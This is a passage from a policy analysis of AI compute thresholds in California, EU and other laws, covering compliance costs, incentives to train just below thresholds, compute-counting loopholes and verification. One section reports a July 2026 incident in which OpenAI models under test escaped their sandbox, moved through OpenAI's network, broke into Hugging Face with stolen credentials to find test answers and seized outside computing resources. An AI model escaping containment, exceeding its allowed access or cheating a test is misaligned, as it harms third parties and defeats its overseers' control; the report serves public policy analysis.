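None of these laws has an equivalent of the American rule on cash deposits, which makes it a crime to deliberately keep deposits below $10,000 to avoid reporting. A developer may openly stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations solely to avoid California's duties.

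### How high is the step?

None of these laws states what its duties cost, and the nearest official estimates are for related rules. In 2021 a team led by the think tank CEPS estimated for the European Commission that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the *quality management system* that the AI Act requires for high-risk products, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Such a system is a set of documented internal procedures, which makes it roughly comparable to a safety framework. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to carry out the reporting required by Executive Order 14110, and estimated that the paperwork would take all the affected companies together about 5,000 hours a year, which is the working time of two or three people.

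Both figures are too low for a large developer under the present laws, because they leave out testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them against skilled thieves. A rough and deliberately generous upper figure for compliance is $10 million a year, enough to pay for 20 specialists at $500,000 each. That is about a tenth of Clark's estimate of the computing cost of a single run of 10^26 operations.

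Crossing the threshold probably adds well under $10 million to an established developer's costs. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily, and the European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed its code of practice. A company that would have tested its model and guarded it against theft anyway pays only for the extra reporting and, in Illinois, the auditor.

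Some possible costs are much harder to estimate. A published framework gives the attorney general, journalists and competitors a standard for judging the company, and an auditor may find that the company has broken its own promises. In Europe, a provider that breaches its duties could lose access to the market, which would cost far more than any American penalty. But providers below 10^25 could also lose access if they breach the ordinary rules, so only part of that risk comes from crossing the threshold.

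Crossing the threshold also burdens smaller companies proportionally more, because writing a framework and paying an auditor cost much the same whether a developer earns $600 million or $50 billion. At $10 million a year, a generous estimate, compliance would take 1.7 percent of the smaller company's revenue and 0.02 percent of the larger one's. Under the American state laws, a developer with $499 million in revenue would avoid most of that cost however much compute it used.

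## How much would a developer gain by staying below?

A developer that stops just short of a compute threshold saves the cost of the added duties but gets a weaker model than it wanted. The simple calculation below illustrates roughly when that trade is worth making, but it is not an estimate from a published study. It adapts the method of Kleven and Waseem (2013) in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, the journal version of their work on Pakistani taxpayers. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, a review of this research, notes that economists have begun to use the method outside tax.

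### The choice in symbols

A developer buys an amount of training compute, *C*, at a price *p* per operation. Assume that each doubling of compute is worth the same sum to the developer, so that extra operations bring less and less. Its net gain is then

*v* ln *C* − *pC*

where ln is the natural logarithm and *v* is an amount of money that reflects how much the developer values capability. A doubling of compute is worth about 0.69*v*.

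Without any rule, the developer adds compute until one more operation is worth what it costs. The next operation is worth *v*/*C* and costs *p*, so the developer stops at *C*₀ = *v*/*p* and spends *pC*₀ = *v* on compute.

Now add a fixed compliance cost, *K*, for any run above a threshold, *T*. A developer that wanted *T* or less carries on as before. One that wanted more can train the model it planned and pay *K*, or it can stop at *T*. Stopping even earlier would only lose operations that were worth more than their price. The two options bring:

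- train as planned: *v* ln *C*₀ − *pC*₀ − *K*
- stop at the threshold: *v* ln *T* − *pT*

Stopping is better if *K* is greater than *v* ln(*C*₀/*T*) − *p*(*C*₀ − *T*), which is the value of the lost compute minus the money saved by not buying it. Let *x* = *C*₀/*T*, the planned run as a multiple of the threshold. Since *v* = *pC*₀ = *pxT*, the developer stops at *T* when

*K* > *pT* (*x* ln *x* − *x* + 1)

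Here *pT* is the computing cost of a run at the threshold. A developer that wanted 10 percent more than *T* loses only about 0.5 percent of that cost by stopping at *T*, because the operations it gives up were worth only slightly more than their price. A developer that wanted twice *T* loses 39 percent.

For plans just above the threshold, the loss from staying below it grows with the square of the distance, so even a small compliance cost *K* affects a fairly wide range of plans. Cutting *K* to a quarter only halves that range, which matters for proposals to split one large step into several smaller ones.

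### What a run costs now

Putting dollars on this requires a current price for training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, divide the number of operations by what a chip completes in an hour, then multiply by the hourly price. Nvidia's H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Training uses only part of that speed, and Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main stage. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), that was the price in an index of actual rentals in mid-October. At 35 percent of full speed:

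10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 80 million chip-hours

80 million × $2.74 ≈ $220 million

A run of 10^25 operations would cost about $22 million. These figures are rough. If the chips ran at 15 percent of full speed, the larger run would cost more than $500 million. A developer that owns its chips would pay less. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that estimates based on rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as a detailed calculation of developers' own hourly costs. Clark estimated only $104 million in 2024, mainly by assuming 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast.

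The table applies the $220 million and $22 million figures to three levels of compliance cost.

| Compliance cost as a share of a run at the threshold | In dollars at 10^26 | In dollars at 10^25 | Developers stop at the threshold if they wanted up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4.4 million | $0.44 million | 1.21 times *T* |
| 20% | $44 million | $4.4 million | 1.70 times *T* |
| 100% | $220 million | $22 million | 2.72 times *T* |

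The generous compliance estimate of $10 million a year is about 4.5 percent of the cost of a run at 10^26 operations. A developer that trains one such model a year would stop at the threshold if it had otherwise wanted to use up to 1.32 × 10^26 operations. That limit would be about 1.46 times the threshold if computing for the run cost $110 million, and about 1.20 times if it cost $510 million. For an established company that already tests its models, the added compliance cost may be closer to $1 million, which lowers the limit to 1.10 times the threshold.

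The same $10 million is 45 percent of the cost of a training run at Europe's 10^25 threshold, so developers that wanted to use up to 2.1 times that much compute would stay below the threshold instead. This probably overstates the incentive, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. If a developer expects a one-in-four chance of designation, its expected saving falls by a quarter and the 2.1 figure drops to 1.93.

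Companies at the frontier want far more compute than staying below either threshold would allow. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. A developer planning a run that size would stop at 10^26 only if compliance cost more than about $890 million, and at 10^25 only if it cost more than about $3.2 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, or about $10 million every two hours.

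The calculation therefore implies that the developers tempted to stay below a threshold are mostly those whose plans already fall slightly above it, and they may not stay in that range for long. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about five times a year. A developer whose plans grew that fast would pass from 10^26 to 1.32 × 10^26 in about two months, so avoiding the threshold might only mean keeping one model slightly smaller.

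### How quickly better methods make up the loss

A developer that wanted to use *x* times the threshold *T* but stops at *T* can reach the capability it gave up, without more compute, once algorithms become *x* times as efficient. That takes log₂(*x*) doublings of efficiency, or 0.40 doublings for a developer that wanted 1.32 times the threshold and 1.44 for one that wanted 2.72 times.

Estimates of the doubling time vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, counting better training data as well as better algorithms, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with nine months in the Institute for Law & AI's older estimate. At that tenfold rate, the developer that wanted 1.32 times the threshold would make up the shortfall in about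 six weeks, and the one that wanted 2.72 times in about five months. At twofold a year, they would need about five months and 17 months, respectively.

Other studies that Epoch AI lists have central estimates between 3 and 20 times a year. One of them, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated 6 times and checked this by looking for newer models that matched older ones with less compute.

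Recovery could be slower for a developer whose compute stays fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important improvements raise efficiency more in larger training runs. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Part of the measured progress therefore comes from developers making their runs bigger, and a developer held at a threshold can't do that. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency would double about every 13 months if compute stayed at 10^18 operations. But 10^18 is a hundred-millionth of California's threshold of 10^26, and nobody has run such experiments anywhere near that scale.

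More recent data suggest faster progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that the models' error in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. More compute can lower error, as can better methods, so this finding does not give a new doubling time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that measured gains in the models' overall capability had not sped up as much.

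A developer that stops below the threshold can recover the lost capability through later improvements, but a competitor that crossed it benefits from the same improvements. The developer therefore remains about six weeks behind in the first example, or five months in the second. Greater efficiency doesn't reduce the developer's loss from stopping in this calculation. If every operation achieves twice as much, the smaller and the larger model gain equally in value, and the difference between them stays the same. But it does increase the public's exposure, because a model below the threshold soon has the abilities that once required a run above it.

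### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that value rises smoothly with compute, but if customers strongly prefer the best model, losing a small lead over competitors could cost a developer far more than a few percent of its computing bill. The developer would also be weakening a model that took a large research investment, for the sake of $10 million. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only 10 to 23 percent of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

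On the other hand, some operations add much more capability than others. In an article written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a test of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent. Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's initial training, though OpenAI has not published the figures. A developer near a threshold could shift compute towards such methods and lose less than the formula predicts.

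Crossing the threshold may help a developer's reputation if publishing a safety framework reassures customers, which would offset some of the burden of crossing. A developer that openly keeps its model small to stay below may invite suspicion. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it when it might well be caught. This suggests there will be little evasion, but the argument applies much less to a company that lawfully trains a smaller model.

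Crossing a threshold may also reveal secrets to competitors. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on the company's training progress and acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Competitors can learn something about the size of a training run from a report that California requires only for models above 10^26, unless the developer publishes the same report for smaller models too.

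Compliance costs also overlap. A company that stays below 10^26 avoids duties in California, New York and Illinois at once, but one that complies can reuse much of the same work in all three. If its model is above 10^25 and on sale in Europe, it has already done some of that work, so crossing 10^26 adds less cost.

Finally, the formula treats *K* as the compliance cost of a single training run, but a safety framework covers a whole company. A developer that trains five frontier models a year could spread $10 million in compliance costs over all of them, at $2 million each. It would save the full amount only if it kept all five below the threshold. Once one model has crossed the threshold, stopping another at 10^26 saves only the work specific to that model, such as its release report and risk assessment.

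### Why a high step is not enough

Tuttle detected no response by crack dealers to the 280-gram threshold, where the minimum sentence rises by five years, and attributed the excess of cases just above it to prosecutors. Yet if step height alone determined how people respond, dealers should respond far more strongly than AI developers. A dealer who planned to carry 285 grams could avoid the higher minimum by leaving six grams at home, so the formula would predict a cluster of dealers just below the threshold, even with a low chance of arrest.

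A threshold invites gaming only when the same person knows where it is, controls the measured quantity, and gains more than they lose by changing it.

| Who | Knew the threshold? | Controlled the measured quantity? | What they stood to gain | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack dealers at 280 grams | Unclear | Partly; prosecutors add up the sales | Up to five years less in prison, if caught | None detected |
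| Federal prosecutors at 280 grams | Yes | Largely, through charges and evidence | A stronger threat of a long sentence | A minority probably raised weights |
| Pakistani wage earners just above a tax cut-off | Often not | Partly | More money and more free time | About 10 percent moved |
| Nvidia in 2022 | Yes | Yes | Sales worth billions of dollars | A redesigned chip within about a month |

People don't always understand a rule, even when it is public. Kleven and Waseem found that Pakistanis who had filed tax returns before were less likely to mistakenly report an income just above a cut-off. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) develops a way to detect people who mistake a sudden jump in their tax bill for a change in the tax rate. AI companies employ lawyers to prevent such mistakes.

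People also often lack full control over the number that a cut-off applies to. Pakistani wage earners had less scope than the self-employed to change their incomes, which helps explain why fewer of them moved. But Kleven and Waseem found that those who did move hit the cut-off very precisely, which suggests that the hard part was changing their income at all. An AI developer has more control because it plans the size of a training run in advance.

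The cost of changing course matters most when the gain is small. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* makes the same point about workers' responses to tax changes. An AI developer's gain from staying below the threshold can never exceed *K*, and it shrinks as the planned run gets larger. Redesigning a model or delaying its release also costs money. If that cost were $5 million, a developer facing a $10 million compliance cost would stop at 10^26 only if it had wanted to use no more than 1.22 times that amount, compared with 1.32 times if changing course were free. If redesign or delay cost more than $10 million, no developer would stop.

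All of this assumes that the developer stays below the threshold by training a smaller model. If it can instead train the model it wanted and leave some operations out of the count, it gives up no capability and saves all of *K*.

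## What counts towards the training total, and who does the counting?

The total that a developer compares with a compute threshold depends on which work the developer includes. Before release, a company may run experiments, train a large base model, have other models write extra training data, and refine the result. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of *pre-training*, the long stage in which a model learns from a huge general dataset. They leave out test runs and *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset.

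### Two estimates of the same run

A developer can estimate the total from its hardware or from the model's design. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both methods. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

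The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and a utilization of 50 percent, the total is about 10^23 operations.

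A developer can read the chip-hours from a log or a bill, but it has to measure or assume the utilization. A run at California's threshold needs roughly 80 million hours on H100s. For that many hours, the total is 8.5 × 10^25 at 30 percent utilization, which is below the threshold, and 1.1 × 10^26 at 40 percent, which is above it.

The design method, which the Commission calls architecture-based, usually uses the formula for dense models, which counts six operations per parameter for each token. The developer knows the number of parameters and tokens, so it has less to guess, but the formula covers only the training that the developer enters into it. The two methods can also give different totals even when the developer reports honestly. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. A hardware log may include this repeated work, but the formula leaves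 it out, and the Commission doesn't require providers to count it.

Providers may use any method that, in their best judgment, is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. That margin is wide for a figure that determines whether a model crosses a legal threshold. A provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 operations may have used 1.17 × 10^25, and crossed the European threshold without knowing it. The European Commission allows the margin partly because providers have to make their first estimate before training starts, and it expects them to record their assumptions. Even so, a provider with two defensible estimates has a reason to report the lower one, and an official would struggle to call it false.

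### What the EU and California include

The AI Act applies its threshold to cumulative compute, which the European Commission takes to mean all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material that a model has produced. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on only the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it builds a model from the parameters of earlier models, it must also count the compute used to train them.

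Providers may leave out:

- safety tests and other evaluations
- research that helps only by teaching the staff something, including failed experiments
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that grade a new model's answers
- the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible

The total can keep growing after release. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of pre-training through all later development by its provider. A provider that expected to stay below 10^25 therefore has to keep tracking the model's total as it updates the model.

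California's SB 53 gives much less detail on counting. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the statute, includes in the total the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, with rewards for good results. The statute doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or a margin of error. It lists what the total "shall include" without making clear whether the list is complete, so lawyers could argue either way about anything it leaves out.

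### Four gaps in the count

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four techniques that can make a model more capable without a matching rise in its official training total. They wrote under Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked, and before the Commission published its guidelines, but these techniques also raise questions under the current laws.

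| Technique | Adjustment proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute | Counts in full | Counts in full |
| Reusing an existing model, for example as a teacher | Cover the new model if its teacher was above the threshold, or lower the threshold about tenfold | The teacher's training doesn't count, but generating non-public data does | No mention |
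| Expanding a smaller model into a larger one | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth | The smaller model's training counts | Probably counts, as a material modification |
| Spending more compute each time the model is used | Convert the excess into training compute and add it | Doesn't count | No mention |

The executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold, continued training it, and described the extra work as fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to catch this disguised retraining without covering ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. More than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models were already on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

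They therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that makes a detectable difference. In the data they used, prediction error varied by about 1 percent through chance, so they required an improvement of 2 percent. Error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15, which gives

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer thus needs about 14.4 percent more compute, which they rounded up to 15.

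The EU and California closed this gap more simply by counting all fine-tuning operations, which also avoids creating another cut-off. Under the 15 percent proposal, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could be fine-tuned with 14 percent more and still count as below 10^26, although its real total would be about 1.03 × 10^26.

Counting everything has the drawback of including training meant to make a model safer, such as teaching it to refuse criminal requests. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes exempting work that only reduces risks to society, if the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. If safety training takes less than 1 percent of the total, the exemption would affect only models very close to the threshold.

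Reuse is the largest remaining accounting gap. In *distillation*, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a teacher, which is usually larger. Pistillo and Villalobos allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold, but that estimate is high. They infer it partly from students about a tenth the size of their teachers, which doesn't prove that a student can reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

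Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from a stronger "teacher" model, DeepSeek's R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 left out the cost of training R1. They say that teacher models counted towards the training total in the Commission's draft guidelines but not in the final version.

The AI Act still covers a teacher model if its developer puts it on the European market. Pistillo and Villalobos worried about a teacher that the developer never releases. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. It is debatable whether training a student model counts as such a process.

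In *model expansion*, a developer uses a smaller trained model as part of a larger one and then trains the result. Experiments have found that this saves 20 to 76 percent of training compute. Counting the smaller model's training towards the total only partly corrects for this, because the new model still reaches a given ability with fewer operations than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold to compensate. That would be hard to administer, because the saving depends on the method and the developer could dispute the regulator's estimate. Other improvements in algorithms also save compute, so it is not obvious why the law should correct for this one alone.

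The last gap is *inference*, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A model can often do better by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can improve a model about as much as training it with 100 times more compute. Under their proposal, a model trained with 10^24 operations but run with 1,000 times the usual compute would be treated as if it had been trained with 10^26 operations.

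Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that neither the AI Act nor the executive order attached any duty to inference compute. Adding it to the training total would be difficult because, after a model's release, users can choose how much compute each request uses, so the same model might be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute on a small share of tasks, but cautions that a model as old as GPT-4 might not be able to use most of it. Cost is also a limit, because a developer pays for training once but someone has to pay for the extra inference on every request.

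### The one-third rule

Companies also modify models that others have trained. The AI Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on a provider's legal duties. The European Commission thinks this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

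For an original model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that puts the line at 10^25. A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original total instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

The rule creates a second cliff. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, with the extra duties that brings, if it crosses the one-third line, but generally not if it stays just below. Yet by the formula Pistillo and Villalobos used, a third more compute lowers prediction error by only about 4 percent.

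*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that compute thresholds for fine-tuning are easy to measure, but that a company could stop just below them. They also miss modifications that make a model more dangerous with very little compute, which may include removing its safeguards.

The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. But this gives companies that modify the largest models a lot of room. If the original took 5 × 10^26 operations, as Grok 4 did, a modifier could use almost 1.7 × 10^26 before reaching the Commission's threshold, which is well above California's threshold. A modifier that couldn't learn or estimate the original total would reach the Commission's threshold at one-fiftieth of that amount. Two companies could therefore do identical work but have different duties because only one of the original developers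 published its compute.

What counts also depends on who does the fine-tuning. If the original provider fine-tunes its own model, or has someone else do it, every operation adds to the model's total. California is more lenient towards outside modifiers. The definition of a frontier developer in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* covers a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Under that wording, a start-up doesn't become a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning another company's frontier model.

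*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the EU lacks a clear definition of a model, which leaves it unclear whether the law covers certain modified models. The one-third rule probably affects few companies so far. In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to be large enough to meet it, and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### Who checks the number?

A defendant can dispute an inflated drug weight from prosecutors before a judge, but no opposing party is there to object when an AI developer undercounts its compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the EU and the United States relied on developers' figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

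Officials know least about companies that report being below a threshold or report nothing. When a provider crosses 10^25, it must notify the European Commission, giving its total to two significant figures and explaining how it calculated that figure. Providers that conclude they are below send no such notification, so officials may never see the calculation unless they ask for it. In California, developers don't have to state a frontier model's training compute, even in its release report.

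In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed that providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. They also wanted clearer guidance on how certain a provider must be that it will cross the threshold. Officials could compare an early notification with later records.

Cloud companies already keep some of the necessary records, because they log chip types and hours of use for billing. Ansari rates this as a check that regulators could use now, but each company sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover developers' own data centers. Software has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against deliberate attempts to disguise training. Electricity meters can reveal a large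 computing cluster, but they can't by themselves distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

A counter on the chip would measure compute more directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but they are meant for debugging and weren't designed to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become common enough.

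Even a complete log of chip use wouldn't show which model the work was for, so a developer that runs many experiments on the same chips has to decide which ones contributed to a particular model. Casper and colleagues propose that developers list each activity in a report, show the calculation and justify anything they left out, so that an auditor can check it. The annual audits in Illinois will cover only large frontier developers, so a company that wrongly concludes it is below the threshold would not hire the auditor who might catch the mistake.

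An employee may be better placed than an official to notice missing compute. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation. A company that hid a run above 10^26 would still be a frontier developer, because that status depends on the training itself, whether or not the company reports it. But these protections cover only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules the chips, or an accountant who pays for them, might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

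The penalties for false statements also have gaps. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks doesn't mention compute totals, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that concealed a frontier model would more clearly violate its duty to publish the required documents. The European Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify it of a qualifying model, and the extra duties apply from the moment the model qualified, even if officials discover it much later.

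These penalties give companies good reason not to hide a run far above the threshold. They do much less to stop a provider whose reasonable estimates range from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 from choosing the lower figure and reporting nothing. California has at least recognized the problem. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by 1 January 2027, and the statute directs it to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

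## Have AI developers kept their models below the thresholds?

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases considerably less. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, McCandlish thought outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Claude models need. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

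Some of the world's most capable models therefore fall outside California's definition of "frontier models". This could be because developers are dodging the threshold or because it is out of date.

McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not explain how Anthropic counts. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, relays McCandlish's later clarification that the figure includes training after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning. Anthropic therefore did not get below 10^26 by leaving out that whole stage. But it may or may not have counted the compute used to generate synthetic data or train teacher models, which SB 53 doesn't mention. "Most" also leaves room for some models above the threshold.

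Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, and McCandlish expects that change to cover more Claude models. If he is right, some Claude models must lie between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU AI Act already presumes high-impact capabilities.

### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

McCandlish also said that the 10^26 threshold had left a serious incident outside the rules. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models were in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access,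 and inferred that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. A California State Assembly committee analysis adds that they took over outside computing resources along the way.

State officials said a hack involving OpenAI models did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). KQED gives two reasons, both unrelated to compute. Developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The hack would therefore have been exempt even if every model involved had been trained with far more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as the ones involved, but AI companies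 generally keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't check whether the compute threshold also excluded them. The incident exposed a gap in the law, but it is weak evidence about the compute threshold.

The hack did change the politics. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that its Government Operations Agency prepared with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

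*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a report recommending that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, instead of letting them write their own. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would have to report more kinds of incident. They would also need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of these main proposals depends on the size of a training run. If legislators adopted standards for every developer, a company would gain less by keeping a model below 10^26 operations.

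### How many models are above the thresholds?

In April 2025, outside estimates put two publicly available models above 10^26 operations and about 30 above 10^25. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how fast those numbers would grow:

| | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
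| Above 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

They began with the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to serving users, experiments and other work. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. When models from those years are grouped into tenfold bands by training compute, each band used roughly ten times as much compute in total as the band below it. Each model in the higher band also used about ten times as much, so every band contained roughly the same number of models.

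The forecast assumes that this pattern continues and that leading models grow along with budgets. McCandlish's disclosure casts some doubt on that. If large companies keep releasing many of their leading models below 10^26, the forecast for that threshold will probably be too high. Kumar and Manning warned that legal duties could make companies less willing to release models above a threshold, which would also lower the count. A shortfall could therefore result from developers avoiding the threshold or from changes in how they build models, and the totals alone would not be enough to tell which.

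Estimates for individual models don't rise steadily either. In the Epoch AI database that Kumar and Manning used, the largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations. The largest of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was smaller, at 3.8 × 10^25. Grok 4 then took about 5 × 10^26, more than ten times as much as GPT-4o.

### Why would a leading model be below the line?

Avoiding regulation is only one possible reason for a model to fall below a threshold. Developers could have other reasons to limit training compute, or to get more capability out of it, even if no law mentioned compute.

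| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Avoidance | Many totals just below the threshold and few just above it, with totals shifting when the threshold moves |
| Better algorithms | Widely scattered totals, and newer models that match older ones with less compute |
| Cost of serving users | Fairly small models trained on a great deal of text, often with help from a larger model |
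| Chip supply | Totals that rise when developers get more chips, wherever the threshold is |
| More reinforcement learning | Large gains between models that began with similar pre-training |

McCandlish's statement fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law. A developer that limits a model's training compute solely to escape the duties should stop just short of 10^26, because using even less would make the model less capable without removing any more duties. Many Claude models were considerably below that. Anthropic has also asked for a stricter threshold, which McCandlish expects to affect his company more than most others. And if Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26, it is already a frontier developer, so keeping other models below the threshold would avoid only the duties specific to those models. Still, nothing McCandlish said rules out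 that one or two Claude models were kept just under the threshold for legal reasons.

The evidence for improved algorithms is better. Cotra and Denain found that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text has fallen much faster since early 2026. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks that gains in compute efficiency, rather than more compute, are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

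Efficiency explains why a model below the threshold can be so capable, but not why the developer stopped there, since a better method also improves a larger run. At rental prices, 10^26 operations cost roughly $220 million, or about 2 percent of Anthropic's computing bill of almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Anthropic could have afforded much larger runs, so it must have had some other reason to keep these models small.

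The cost of serving users is a plausible reason for models to stay below the thresholds. Running a dense model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens will have used as much computation in service as in training once it has processed 45 trillion tokens for users. The developer of a popular model may save far more by giving it fewer parameters than by cutting the training run, and having fewer parameters also reduces the total computation used in training.

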